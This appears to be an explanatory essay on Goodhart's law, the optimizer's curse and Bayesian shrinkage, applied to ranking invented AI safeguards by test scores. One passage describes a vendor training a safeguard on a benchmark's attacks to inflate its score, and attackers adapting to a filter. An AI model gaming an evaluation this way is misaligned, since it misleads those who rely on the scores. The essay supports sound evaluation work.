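Goodhart's law comes from a remark that the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. Its best-known form is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the law and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it.

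*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four mechanisms. In each, someone uses a measure M to pursue a goal G, and the relationship between M and G breaks down.

The regressional kind of Goodhart's law is the optimizer's curse in a more general form. In the simplest model, a safeguard's test score M equals its true value G plus random noise, so selecting for a high M also selects for high noise. Manheim and Garrabrant consider everything that scores above a threshold, not only the top scorer, but the reason for the overestimate is the same.

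They write that this effect cannot be avoided with an inexact measure, whereas *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as seemingly the easiest kind to beat, using Bayesian methods. The two claims are compatible, since a Bayesian correction can make expectations realistic without removing the noise. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. A coach could measure height perfectly and still be disappointed, because height is only part of what makes a good player. Transfer error is a similar problem.

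How much harm this does depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when the errors are normally distributed. But if very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution, and more common than equally large differences in true value, then among the top scores a higher score can go with a lower true value. The top scorer may then be a poor choice as well as an overestimated one.

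In the extremal kind of Goodhart's law, selection leads to conditions in which the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of instruments that underreport wind speeds above their design limits. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate on past data but badly wrong about the treatment it ranks highest. None of the predicted benefit is real, even though past treatments were assigned at random and the analysts used separate parts of their sample to choose and evaluate treatments.

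The causal kind of Goodhart's law occurs when changing the measure doesn't change the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a model trained to predict the quality of answers. If informative answers tend to be long, the model may learn to reward length, and selecting answers with high scores will then produce longer answers that are no better.

In the adversarial kind, someone with different goals exploits the measure. If A's vendor knows that buyers rank safeguards by a particular test, it might train A on that test's attacks until A scores 52%, even though A still stops only 37% of other attacks. The remedy is to test A on attacks the vendor has never seen. Attackers who study A after its release and change their methods could cause the same drop from 52% to 37%. The company would then have to keep updating both the test and the safeguard.

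### Telling the causes apart

Repeating a test with the same prompts may reveal very little, because a filter that always treats a prompt the same way will get the same score again, whatever the reason for the first score. Testing on new prompts of the same kind shows how much of the score was due to luck in the choice of prompts. Testing on new kinds of material that better represent real use also reveals transfer error.

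The table gives the approximate scores to expect if A has fallen from 52% to 37% and a single cause is responsible.

| Cause (invented example) | New prompts, same kind | New material, closer to real use | Other evidence for this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer's curse, from sampling error | 37% | 37% | Rejected safeguards score slightly higher on average when retested |
| Optimizer's curse, from transfer error | 52% | 37% | Rejected safeguards do slightly better on the new material on average |
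| Auction winner's curse | 37% | 37% | Rival bidders had lower estimates |
| Regression to the mean | 37% | 37% | Unusually low scores rise on retesting |
| Publication bias | 37% | 37% | Unpublished trials had lower scores |
| Optimism bias, from easy test attacks | 52% | 37% | Safeguards adopted regardless of score also fall short |
| Goodhart's law, from training on the test | 52% | 37% | A does worse only on attacks unlike those in the test |
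| Goodhart's law, from attackers adapting | 52% | 37% with current attacks | A did well at first and then declined |

A second score of 52% on similar prompts therefore doesn't rule out the optimizer's curse. Safeguard A may have won because the test happened to suit it, and more prompts of the same kind would suit it just as well.

The size of the fall also helps the company judge whether luck explains it. A's standard error is 15 points, so luck could easily explain a 15-point fall. For B, whose standard error is 5 points, the same fall would be three standard errors. If five equally good safeguards each had a standard error of 5 points, the chance that any of them scored 15 points too high through sampling error would be less than 1%. If B's score fell by 15 points, the company should therefore look for a cause other than luck.

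A company with records of many past choices can check for selection more directly by looking for two patterns that a constant optimism bias alone would not produce. In Eliasson and Fosgerau's model, if forecasts equal true values plus independent noise, the overestimate is smaller for selected projects that turn out better. Selection also causes larger overestimates when more options compete.

Several causes can contribute to the same fall. If A scored 45% on 100 new prompts of the same kind and 37% in use, the company might attribute about 7 of the 15 points to sampling luck and 8 to the difference between the test and real use. The split would be rough because the second test has a standard error of 5 points.

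## How uneven precision and cost ratios lead to the wrong choice

The optimizer's curse can make a company's forecast too optimistic without changing which safeguard it chooses. But the choice also becomes unreliable when the company has tested some safeguards more thoroughly than others, or when it ranks them by dividing one uncertain figure by another.

### Why equally precise estimates still pick the best option

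Suppose, in the invented example, that safeguards of this kind truly stop either 30% or 45% of harmful attempts, and that both types are equally common. A company tests several of them, each with a standard error of 5 points and normally distributed errors. A score of 37.5%, halfway between the two values, makes both types equally likely. Each additional point multiplies the odds that the safeguard is a 45% one by about 1.8, so the odds are 4.5 to 1 at a score of 40% and 49 to 1 at 44%. Since a higher score always means better odds, the top scorer is the company's best choice.

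The same reasoning works for any range of true values if the company has the same prior for every option, meaning the same probability distribution for its true value before seeing the test result. The errors must also be such that a higher score is always evidence for a higher true value. This condition holds when errors are normally distributed with the same spread, but *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) shows that it may not hold when errors have very long tails.

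In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator that compares 30 options by the lives they save per million dollars. The true effects had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives, and the errors had a standard deviation of 50. Over 10,000 runs, the top estimate was typically about 50 lives too high, or roughly 25% above the true figure. But the top-ranked option was the best in a narrow majority of runs, and in most of the others it was among the best three. Correcting the estimates would have made the evaluator's forecast more accurate without changing which option it chose.

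### How noisier estimates reach the top

Safeguard A scored 52% with a standard error of 15 points, and B scored 44% with a standard error of 5. If the true value of each is again either 30% or 45%, each additional point in A's trial multiplies the odds that its true value is 45% by only 1.07. Those odds are 2.6 to 1 for A, given its score, and 49 to 1 for B. On average, a safeguard with A's result would stop 41% of attempts, and one with B's result would stop almost 45%. The company should buy B, although its score is 8 points lower.

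The exact figures depend on there being only two possible true values. With a wider range of values, the size of A's disadvantage depends on how much such safeguards really differ, and the Bayesian correction accounts for this by shrinking noisier estimates further.

Uneven precision also affects which safeguard ranks first. If all five safeguards truly stopped 40% of attempts and kept their standard errors of 15, 5, 5, 5 and 10 points, A would rank first about 34% of the time, E about 25%, and B, C and D about 14% each.

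The problem gets worse when there are many poorly tested options. Suppose B truly stops 41% of attempts and is compared with ten new methods that each truly stop 35%. If every test has a standard error of 5 points, B ranks first about 39% of the time. If the new methods' standard error is 15 points and B's is still 5, B ranks first only about 4% of the time, and the best score among the new methods averages 58%.

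The organisational theorist James March published a model of competition in 1991 that leads to a similar result. As *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes it, each firm's performance comes from a normal distribution with its own mean and spread. As the number of competitors grows, the firm with the largest spread is increasingly likely to perform best, whatever its mean. Weak firms therefore have a reason to take excessive risks, since they could not otherwise finish first.

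The vendor of a weak safeguard could benefit from a small trial in the same way. If the safeguard truly stops 35% of attempts, it has a 20% chance of outscoring B in a test with a standard error of 5 points, and a 35% chance in a test with a standard error of 15 points.

In another simulation, titotal kept 15 of the 30 options as they were and gave the other 15 errors with a standard deviation of 200. The true effects in both groups came from the same distribution, so neither group was better on average. The top estimate came from the noisier group 93% of the time, but a better-measured option would usually have been the right choice. Choosing the top estimate from the better-measured group saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the top estimate overall.

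The standard deviation of the estimates is √(100² + 50²), or 112 lives, in the better-measured group and √(100² + 200²), or 224, in the noisier one. The highest of 15 estimates therefore averages about 194 lives in the better-measured group and 388 in the noisier one. But true differences account for 80% of the variance in the better-measured group and only 20% in the noisier one, so the true effects of these top-ranked options average about 155 and 78 lives. On average, the noisier group's top-ranked option appears twice as effective as the other group's but is only about half as effective.

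This result depends on the true effects having the same spread in both groups. If the noisier options' true effects had a standard deviation of 400 instead of 100, true differences would account for 80% of the variance in both groups, and the highest estimate in the noisier group would usually belong to a much better option. A safety team may have reason to think that new methods vary more than established ones, with some excellent and many failing. The team would then be wrong to reject new methods just because their estimates are noisy. A precise estimate also doesn't make a poor option worth choosing. Titotal gives the example of buying yourself an Xbox, which you can be very sure will save zero lives.

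One way to avoid the problem is to compare only options with similar evidence. Titotal approves of the charity evaluator GiveWell's decision to limit its top charities fund to programmes supported by many randomised trials. But such a rule excludes any good option that nobody has yet tested well.

### When an extreme score suggests an unreliable test

The evaluator in titotal's simulation could have found out which estimates were noisy. When a company doesn't know how much luck affected a particular result, an extreme score is a reason to suspect that luck played a large part.

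Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu, who study management, modelled this in a 2012 paper in the journal PNAS. In their model, performance depends on merit and on reinforcement, the process by which early success brings further success. Their later paper, *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip*, illustrates reinforcement with an experiment by Salganik and colleagues on a website that offered 48 songs to eight separate groups of people. When the site displayed popular songs prominently, early popularity strongly affected the final ranking. A song of medium quality became the most popular in one group because it happened to do well there early on.

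In the 2012 argument, strong reinforcement turns small early differences into very large ones, so the most extreme results come mainly from settings where reinforcement is strong. Results there depend heavily on early luck and are weak evidence of merit. An observer who sees an extreme result should therefore suspect strong reinforcement and give the result less weight. The very best performers can even have less merit on average than those just below them.

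This explanation requires two conditions. Liu and Tsay explain that merit has to vary less than the strength of reinforcement, or the best performers would still be the most able. Denrell and Liu add that the strength of reinforcement has to differ between settings and be unknown to the evaluator. If everyone knows that reinforcement is strong throughout an industry, an evaluator learns nothing new about it from an extreme result, so the explanation does not apply.

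Liu and Tsay give an example from pop music, based on 8,297 acts in the American singles chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 averaged no better than about 40th to 45th with their next single. Those that peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best predicted position for their next single. This pattern in past data fits the model, but it isn't a direct measurement of talent.

A red-team exercise can have the same structure. If participants share successful tricks, one early discovery lets everyone break the safeguard, while a group without one may make little progress. Suppose safeguards' true values average 40%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The standard error is 5 points in half of all trials and 25 points in the other half, where participants shared their methods. The company sees only each trial's score, not which kind of trial produced it.

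| Score (invented example) | Chance that the trial had the smaller error | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 74% | 41.9% |
| 50% | 59% | 43.1% |
| 55% | 31% | 42.7% |
| 60% | 8% | 41.5% |
| 70% | 0.1% | 41.2% |

A safeguard that scores 60% is likely to be slightly worse than one that scores 50%. The differences in expected true value are small, so the main practical lesson is that a score of 70% is almost worthless as evidence here. The company can do better by asking how the red team worked. Once it knows which trials had the larger error, rather than guessing from the scores, it has only the simpler problem of comparing A with B.

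### Dividing by an uncertain cost

So far every safeguard in the example has cost $1 million a year. Suppose instead that the company estimates E's cost at $0.4 million. E's estimated benefit is only 25 points, but it now leads the list with 62.5 points per million dollars, ahead of A with 52. If E actually costs $0.8 million, its true ratio is 31, the lowest on the list. The optimizer's curse therefore applies to costs too. An option can top a list of ratios because someone has overestimated its benefit or underestimated its cost.

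Cost errors tend to be proportional to the cost, so it is convenient to measure them on a logarithmic scale. An error of 0.3 in the natural logarithm means being wrong by a factor of about 1.35, and an error of 0.4 means a factor of about 1.5. The logarithm of a ratio is the logarithm of the effect minus the logarithm of the cost. If the two errors are independent, with standard deviations of 0.3 for the effect and 0.4 for the cost, the error in the ratio has a standard deviation of

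√(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5,

which corresponds to a factor of about 1.65.

If a company compares ten safeguards with the same true cost and effect, the highest estimated log ratio will be too high by 1.54 × 0.5, or 0.77, on average. The winner's estimated ratio is typically 2.2 times its true value, compared with 1.6 times if costs were known exactly. Cost errors account for 64% of the 0.77 because they have the larger variance. The winner will typically cost about 1.6 times its estimate and deliver about three quarters of the expected benefit.

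A list of cost estimates is also more likely to contain a large error than any single estimate is. With a log error of 0.4, a given estimate has about a 4% chance of being half the true cost or less. With five safeguards, the chance that at least one estimate is this low is about 19%, and that safeguard's ratio will be at least twice as high as it should be.

Errors in estimates of effect and cost may be correlated. If a company overestimates how many users a safeguard will cover, it may overestimate both the benefit and the cost, and the errors partly cancel. A correlation of 0.5 lowers the error in the ratio from 0.5 to 0.36. If the safeguard's promoters overstate its benefit and understate its cost, the errors reinforce each other, and a correlation of −0.5 raises the error in the ratio from 0.5 to 0.61.

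Ratios can also be too high on average even when there is only one option and its cost estimate is unbiased. Suppose a safeguard truly stops 40% of attempts and costs $1 million, and the company's cost estimate is equally likely to be $0.5 million or $1.5 million. The estimated ratio is then either 80 or 27 percentage points per million dollars, which averages 53 instead of 40. This happens because low cost estimates raise the ratio by more than high ones reduce it.

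When Eliasson and Fosgerau simulated the choice of Swedish transport projects, they used cost estimates that were slightly too high on average to keep random cost errors from biasing the estimated benefit-cost ratios before selection. Where those errors had a spread of about 20%, the cost estimates had to be about 4% too high on average.

### What net benefit does and does not cure

Health economists often compare treatments by extra cost per extra quality-adjusted life year (QALY), the equivalent of one year in full health, whereas a safeguard's cost-effectiveness is effect divided by cost. Either ratio is unstable when its denominator is uncertain and close to zero. *A Markov computer simulation model of the economics of neuromuscular blockade*, a study of drugs for patients with severe lung failure, notes that comparing two similarly effective drugs can mean dividing by zero.

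*Net Health Benefits* (1998) proposed an alternative framework because confidence intervals for such ratios are inappropriate in many situations. Its monetary version puts a value on each unit of effect and subtracts the cost:

net benefit = λ × effect − cost,

where λ is the most that the decision maker would pay for one more unit of effect. To compare an option with current practice, analysts use the differences in effect and cost. A positive result means that the additional effect is worth more than it costs.

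Net benefit avoids an ambiguity in negative ratios. Suppose one new filter stops 10 points more than the current one and saves $0.2 million a year, while another stops 10 points fewer and costs $0.2 million more a year. Both have a ratio of −50 points per million dollars, although the company should welcome the first and reject the second. If a point is worth $50,000, their net benefits are +$0.7 million and −$0.7 million. *Aligning opportunity cost and net benefit criteria* lists this as an advantage of net benefit, and also notes that analysts can use the measure to compare several strategies consistently.

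Net benefit is also simpler to average over uncertainty than a ratio. *A Computationally Efficient Method for Probabilistic Parameter Threshold Analysis* notes that an average ratio is interpretable only when there are two options and all the differences in cost and effect are positive. Net benefit is the effect multiplied by a fixed value, minus the cost, so unbiased estimates of effect and cost give an unbiased net benefit, without the bias that comes from dividing by an uncertain cost.

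Net benefit can also save work when there are many options. With ratios, analysts must compare each treatment with the next best one in turn. *Compression systems for venous leg ulcers*, a British analysis, reports net benefit alongside ratios to avoid this complexity, valuing each QALY at £20,000. Analysts can then choose the treatment with the highest net benefit. Both methods lead to the same recommendation when analysts apply them correctly.

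The invented safeguards show how the choice of λ matters. The table values each percentage point of attempts stopped at either $20,000 or $50,000.

| Safeguard (invented) | Points per $1 million | Net benefit at $20,000 per point | Net benefit at $50,000 per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | $0.04m | $1.60m |
| B | 44 | −$0.12m | $1.20m |
| C | 38 | −$0.24m | $0.90m |
| D | 33 | −$0.34m | $0.65m |
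| E, at its estimated cost of $0.4m | 62.5 | $0.10m | $0.85m |
| E, at its true cost of $0.8m | 31 | −$0.30m | $0.45m |

At $50,000 per point, E falls from first place to fourth even with its cost underestimated, because the $0.4 million error doubles its ratio but raises its net benefit by only $0.4 million. At $20,000 per point, however, E still ranks first, and the company would buy a safeguard that loses it $0.3 million a year. With the estimated costs, E ranks first below about $22,000 per point and A ranks first above that.

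The decision maker's willingness to pay is rarely known. *Advantages of the net benefit regression framework for trial-based economic evaluations* recommends treating it as unknown and checking how the preferred option changes as it varies. That may be harder for AI safeguards than for medicines, because blocking another percentage point of attempts has no conventional price and its value depends on the harm each attempt could do.

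Using net benefit does not remove the optimizer's curse either, since Smith and Winkler's theorem applies directly to unbiased estimates of it. Uneven precision also still distorts the ranking. At $50,000 per point, the standard error of net benefit is $0.75 million for A and $0.25 million for B, even if both costs are certain. A's lead of $0.4 million is as doubtful as its 8-point lead in the original test.

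### Filling a budget from a ranked list

Many organisations buy more than one option, working down a ranked list until the money runs out. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis Under Stochastic Uncertainty* (2015) credits Weinstein and others with showing how to allocate a health budget optimally by comparing cost-effectiveness ratios with a cutoff when costs and outcomes are certain. It notes that researchers studying uncertain costs and outcomes had mostly compared only two treatments at a time.

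Even when costs are known exactly, ranking by ratio can waste money if the options are expensive relative to the budget. Suppose the company has $1 million and E really costs $0.4 million. The company buys E first because it ranks highest, leaving $0.6 million, which is not enough for any other safeguard. E stops 25% of attempts, but the same budget would have bought B, which stops about 44%. To avoid this, the company has to compare combinations of safeguards that fit the budget.

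When a company buys several safeguards, the average overestimate per safeguard is smaller than if it bought only the top one, but the total overestimate can be larger. The table shows the case of ten equally good safeguards whose estimates each have a standard error of 5 points.

| Number bought, from the top (invented example) | Average overestimate per safeguard | Total overestimate |
|---|---|---|
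| 1 | 7.7 points | 7.7 points |
| 3 | 5.3 points | 16.0 points |
| 5 | 3.7 points | 18.5 points |
| 7 | 2.3 points | 16.0 points |
| 10 | 0 points | 0 points |

The total overestimate is highest when the company buys half the list, and it disappears when the company buys everything, because nothing is being selected. Adding up the benefits is another mistake if the safeguards overlap, since two filters that each stop 40% of attempts may stop mostly the same ones.

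If the company ranks by ratio, it will also tend to overspend. With log errors of 0.3 in effect and 0.4 in cost, the top five of ten equally good safeguards will on average cost over a quarter more than estimated. A budget that seems to cover five will pay for about four. A contingency reserve based on the average cost error across all ten candidates would be too small, since that average includes the overestimated costs of safeguards the company rejected.

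Buying more options reduces the advantage of the noisy ones. In titotal's mixed simulation, the top estimate came from the noisier half 93% of the time, but with the same figures, only about six of the top ten would come from that half. The better-measured options appear further down the ranking, so a company that buys several options is less likely to miss them all.

When all the estimates are equally precise, however, spreading the money saves fewer lives. With the figures from titotal's original simulation, the top-ranked option truly saves about 183 lives per million dollars on average. If a donor divides the same money equally among the top three, the average falls to about 150, and the average overestimate falls from about 46 lives to 37. Eliasson and Fosgerau proved more generally that a stricter threshold for choosing projects raises both the average true value of the projects that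 pass and their average overestimate.

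## The Bayesian correction: shrinking estimates towards a prior

A company that knows how noisy its estimates are can correct them before it chooses. The correction pulls each estimate towards the value the company would have expected without the test, and pulls noisy estimates further. Smith and Winkler recommended this approach, which they called "disciplined skepticism".

### Deriving the formula

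In the simplest version, the prior for a safeguard's true value μ is normal, with mean m and standard deviation τ. Given μ, the test's estimate V is normally distributed around μ with standard error σ.

1. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of μ after the test is proportional to the prior density times the density of the observed estimate:

   exp[−(μ − m)² / 2τ²] × exp[−(V − μ)² / 2σ²].

2. Multiplying out the squares and collecting the terms that contain μ gives an exponent of

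   −½ [(1/τ² + 1/σ²) μ² − 2(m/τ² + V/σ²) μ].

3. An exponent of the form −½(aμ² − 2bμ) belongs to a normal distribution with mean b/a and variance 1/a. The average true value, given the test result, is therefore

   (m/τ² + V/σ²) / (1/τ² + 1/σ²).

4. Multiplying the top and bottom by τ²σ² turns this into a weighted average:

   posterior mean = w × V + (1 − w) × m, where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

The posterior mean is the corrected estimate, and moving the estimate from V towards m is called shrinkage. The weight w is the share of the variance in test scores that comes from true differences between safeguards. It is also the correlation between two independent tests of the same safeguards, so the posterior mean equals the score that regression to the mean predicts for a second test.

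The true value remains uncertain after the correction. Its standard deviation is σ√w, which is smaller than both the standard error and the prior's standard deviation.

### The corrected ranking of safeguards A to E

Suppose the company in the invented example has records of many earlier safeguards, which stopped 30% of harmful attempts on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. For A, the weight on the estimate is 100 / (100 + 225), or 0.31. The posterior mean is 0.31 × 52 + 0.69 × 30, or 36.8%.

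| Safeguard (invented) | Estimate | Standard error | Weight on estimate | Posterior mean | Remaining standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52% | 15 points | 0.31 | 36.8% | 8.3 points |
| B | 44% | 5 points | 0.80 | 41.2% | 4.5 points |
| C | 38% | 5 points | 0.80 | 36.4% | 4.5 points |
| D | 33% | 5 points | 0.80 | 32.4% | 4.5 points |
| E | 25% | 10 points | 0.50 | 27.5% | 7.1 points |

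After the correction, B replaces A at the top. A's estimate falls by 15 points, which leaves it barely ahead of C, while B's falls by less than 3. E's estimate rises because it was below the prior mean.

B is the better purchase, but its expected lead over A is only 4.4 points, and the uncertainty in that difference is √(8.3² + 4.5²), or 9.4 points. A therefore has a 32% chance of being better than B. B has about a 53% chance of being the best of the five, and A has a little over 25%.

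### Why the expected disappointment is zero

Let k be the option that the company chooses after seeing all the estimates V, and write μ̂ for an option's posterior mean. Once the company has its data, k is fixed, and μ̂(k) is by definition the average of μ(k) given those data. So

E[μ̂(k) − μ(k) | V] = μ̂(k) − E[μ(k) | V] = 0.

The difference averages zero for every possible set of test results, so it also averages zero over all of them. This proof, which *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* sets out line by line, doesn't depend on how the company chose k. Even if the company insisted on buying A because it scored 52%, A's posterior mean of 36.8% would still be a realistic forecast.

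The rule for choosing does affect how much value the company gets. Suppose one company always picks the option with the highest posterior mean, k, and another uses the same data in some other way to pick option j. The average difference in true value between their choices is the average of μ̂(k) − μ̂(j), which can't be negative because μ̂(k) is always at least as high as μ̂(j). *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* gives this argument and notes that Smith and Winkler did not explicitly address whether their method leads to better decisions.

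The result is consistent with the theorem behind the optimizer's curse because the two calculations hold different things fixed. The theorem describes what would happen if the tests were repeated with the same true values, while the correction takes the test results as given and averages over the true values that could have produced them. Smith and Winkler argue for fixing the results because a decision maker knows the estimates but not the true values. A reader quotes their argument in a comment on lukeprog's blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

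As a result, the corrected estimate for a particular safeguard can be biased. If B truly stopped 45% of attempts, its posterior mean would average 42% over repeated tests. If it truly stopped 20%, the average would be 22%. These errors cancel out only across the whole population of safeguards that the prior describes.

The proof also requires the model to include all the data that influenced the choice. Mudd and colleagues illustrate this with two cases from online experiments. The ordinary posterior needs no further adjustment for selection if a business tests many different changes and launches those that pass a threshold, but it does if the business tests one change repeatedly and uses only the tests that passed. The same problem arises if a vendor runs four trials of Safeguard A and publishes only the best one. The formula would reduce the published 52% to 36.8%, which is still too high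 on average because the formula treats 52% as the result of a single trial rather than the best of four.

The prior must be right as well. Suppose five safeguards have true values with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each estimate has a standard error of 10 points. Without a correction, the top estimate is about 8 points too high on average. A company that wrongly believes the true values have a standard deviation of 20 points will give the estimates a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.5, and its forecast will still be about 5 points too high on average. If it believes the standard deviation is 5 points, its forecast will be about 5 points too low.

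A very wide prior gives every estimate a weight close to 1, which leaves it almost unchanged. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* explains why this doesn't contradict the proof. If true values were that spread out, errors would rarely put the wrong option first, so there would be little disappointment to correct. The curse persists when the analyst's prior is wide but the true values are close together.

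### Estimating the prior from the options themselves

Ben-Haim presents the Bayesian method as a possible answer to the curse, but asks where the distributions come from. The estimates themselves provide some of the information needed to set the prior. If the errors are independent, the variance of the estimates is on average τ² + σ². Subtracting the known error variance σ² from the observed variance therefore gives an estimate of τ², and averaging the estimates gives one of m.

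A comment under lukeprog's post describes a hypothetical choice among ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. The first label is 50, with almost no error. The other nine have errors equal to the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and their labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, so the box labelled 60 looks best.

The nine noisy labels average 48.6 and have a variance of about 71.5. The dice alone would produce a variance of 66.5, which leaves only 5 for true differences between the boxes. The weight on each label is therefore 5 / 71.5, or 0.07, and the corrected estimate for the box labelled 60 is 49.4. This makes the box labelled 50 the better choice. The nine boxes with noisy labels each held 45 coins.

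Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes when they treat a single best estimate of the prior as certain. A full hierarchical model instead gives the prior's mean and spread their own probability distributions and averages over their possible values. Smith and Winkler used hierarchical models in their original paper, as did Rogard and colleagues in theirs.

In Smith and Winkler's version, the estimates shrink towards a compromise between the analyst's own prior mean and the average of the options. Suppose the company guesses that the average for safeguards is 30%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and takes the spread between safeguards to be 10 points. The average of the five estimates is 37.6%, with less weight given to the noisy ones. Combining this average with the company's guess gives 33.4%. B's posterior mean is then 41.9% and A's is 39.1%, so the company should still choose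 B, although its lead is smaller.

The spread of the true values is harder to estimate than their mean. One common method compares the weighted variation among the five estimates with what error alone would produce. It puts the spread at about 3 points, in which case all five posterior means would lie between 36% and 40%. Maximum likelihood, another common method, puts the spread at zero, which would mean the safeguards are all equally good. A 95% interval for the spread runs from 0 to about 27 points.

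This uncertainty is large enough to affect the choice. If the company estimates the prior mean from the five scores, B ranks first when the spread is below about 12 points, and A ranks first when it is above that. With a fixed prior mean of 30%, the ranking switches at 18 points. The company therefore can't decide which safeguard to buy from the five test results without outside information about how much such safeguards differ.

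The spread of true values is hard to estimate from any small set of options. When true values vary as much as the errors do, subtracting the error variance from the observed variance gives zero or less about 26% of the time with five equally well-tested options, and about 4% of the time with 20. A full hierarchical model avoids an estimate of exactly zero, but with few options its answer depends heavily on what the analyst assumed about the spread. Records of past safeguards help by adding options to the calculation, provided the new safeguards resemble the old ones.

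### What correlated errors change

The formula is based on the assumption that the safeguards' errors are independent. Testing the safeguards on the same test set can make their errors correlated, in which case the correction should treat the gaps between their scores differently from the overall level of the scores.

Suppose the prior for each of five safeguards has a standard deviation of 10 points, and each estimate has a standard error of 10 points. If the errors are independent, each estimate's distance from the prior mean gets a weight of 0.5. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the weight on each estimate's distance from the group average rises to 0.67, while the weight on the group average's distance from the prior mean falls to 0.25. When errors are correlated in this way, the company should trust the ranking more and the overall level less.

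Ignoring the correlation also distorts the estimate of the prior. Shared errors don't add to the differences between scores, so a company that subtracts the full error variance from the observed variance subtracts too much. In the example, it would estimate the variance of the true values as 50 on average instead of 100, and so would shrink the differences between the safeguards too far.

Shrinking estimates towards a prior mean can't correct an error that all the scores share if that mean is estimated only from those scores. If the test prompts are so easy that every safeguard scores 15 points too high, the estimated prior mean will also be 15 points too high, and so will every corrected estimate. To correct the overall level, the company needs evidence from outside the test, such as the performance of earlier safeguards in live use.

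If a company treats related prompts in a safeguard's test as independent, its standard error will be too small and it will shrink the estimate too little. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton et al., 2025) presents a hierarchical model for this problem. The model groups prompts with similar meanings and gives all the prompts in a group the same probability of success. It treats the number of groups as unknown.

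They tested it on four sets of attacks from Garak, a security testing tool, against two small language models. Conventional methods overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. On prompts not used to fit it, the new model's average prediction errors were 4% to 73% smaller. For one set of attacks, it also narrowed the gap between the two language models, from ordinary success rates of 31% and 21% to corrected rates of 26% and 24%.

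An error of this size could reverse the corrected ranking of A and B. If B's test had 5.6 times fewer independent cases than the company thought, its standard error would be about 12 points instead of 5. B's posterior mean would fall from 41.2% to 35.8%, just below A's 36.8%.

### Global and local shrinkage at Meta

Businesses that run online experiments can estimate a prior from thousands of past results. Mudd and colleagues do this at Meta to correct the estimated effects of product changes. They estimate the spread of true effects from a curated set of past experiments, choosing the value that makes those results most probable. They usually set the prior mean to zero because most changes have small effects.

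Applying the same prior to every experiment is called global shrinkage, and it leads to the formula derived above. Its weakness is that it pulls an exceptional result just as strongly, in proportion, as an ordinary one. Mudd and colleagues therefore propose hybrid shrinkage, which adjusts the prior variance for each experiment. In their simplified version, the variance τ² is replaced by

[(V − m)² + τ²] / 4.

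Under hybrid shrinkage, an estimate far from the prior mean gets a larger prior variance and so shrinks less. Mudd and colleagues prove that the correction approaches zero as the estimate becomes more extreme. But for estimates within about 1.7 prior standard deviations of the mean, hybrid shrinkage is stronger than global shrinkage.

Applying both methods to the invented safeguards shows the difference, with the original prior mean of 30% and standard deviation of 10 points.

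| Safeguard (invented) | Estimate | Global shrinkage | Hybrid shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52% | 36.8% | 38.7% |
| B | 44% | 41.2% | 40.5% |
| C | 38% | 36.4% | 35.0% |
| D | 33% | 32.4% | 31.6% |
| E | 25% | 27.5% | 28.8% |

B still ranks first, but its lead over A falls from 4.4 points to 1.8. To overtake B, A would have to score above 66% under global shrinkage, but 55% would be enough under hybrid shrinkage. Hybrid shrinkage therefore suits a field in which a few options really are far better than the rest. If extreme scores mostly come from unreliable tests, as in Denrell and Liu's model, it reduces them too little.

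Mudd and colleagues used simulations to compare both methods with uncorrected estimates. They drew true effects from a known distribution, added random error, and selected the experiments whose estimates passed a standard significance test. They measured each method's bias, its mean squared error, and how often its 90% intervals contained the true effect.

| Simulated situation | Global shrinkage | Hybrid shrinkage |
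|---|---|---|
| The prior is correct | No bias after selection, and the best results overall | Less accurate than global shrinkage, but deteriorates much more slowly than uncorrected estimates as noise increases |
| The true mean is above the assumed mean of zero | Best when the gap is small, but deteriorates as it grows | Better than uncorrected estimates throughout |
| Very large true effects are more common than the prior assumes | Worse than uncorrected estimates in extreme cases | Better than uncorrected estimates throughout |
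| Selection uses two measures, but the analysis uses only one | Shrinks too far when the measures are strongly correlated, but has the lower squared error | Less bias, but its intervals are wider than necessary |

The last situation breaks the condition that the model must include all the data used to make the choice. An experiment that does well on two related measures is more likely to have a large true effect than one measure alone suggests, so a correction based on one measure lowers the estimate too much. The same could happen if a company chose a filter for both its test score and its record in live use, then corrected the test score without accounting for the live record.

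Simulations can only show how a method performs under the conditions their designers chose. Mudd and colleagues also used 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples, and checked how well each method predicted the second result from the first. The average error, in thousandths, was 1.280 for uncorrected estimates, 1.121 for global shrinkage (12% lower) and 1.012 for hybrid shrinkage (21% lower). Both percentages probably understate the improvement, because the repeat experiments had random errors that no method could predict.

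The intervals improved less than the estimates. In the first version of Mudd and colleagues' paper (November 2025), the 90% intervals contained the repeat result 92% of the time without correction and 91% with either kind of shrinkage. Hybrid shrinkage worked best on these data because some of Meta's experiments had unusually large real effects, and global shrinkage reduced the estimates of those effects too much. AI safeguards may not follow the same pattern, and no company has published a comparable collection of repeated safeguard trials.

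### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

People who evaluate AI systems already use hierarchical models, but mostly to measure performance rather than to correct the bias that comes from picking the option with the best estimate. Google's *LearnLM* (2024), which evaluated a tutoring model, used them because the same people had rated each system several times, and treating those ratings as independent would have made the results look too certain.

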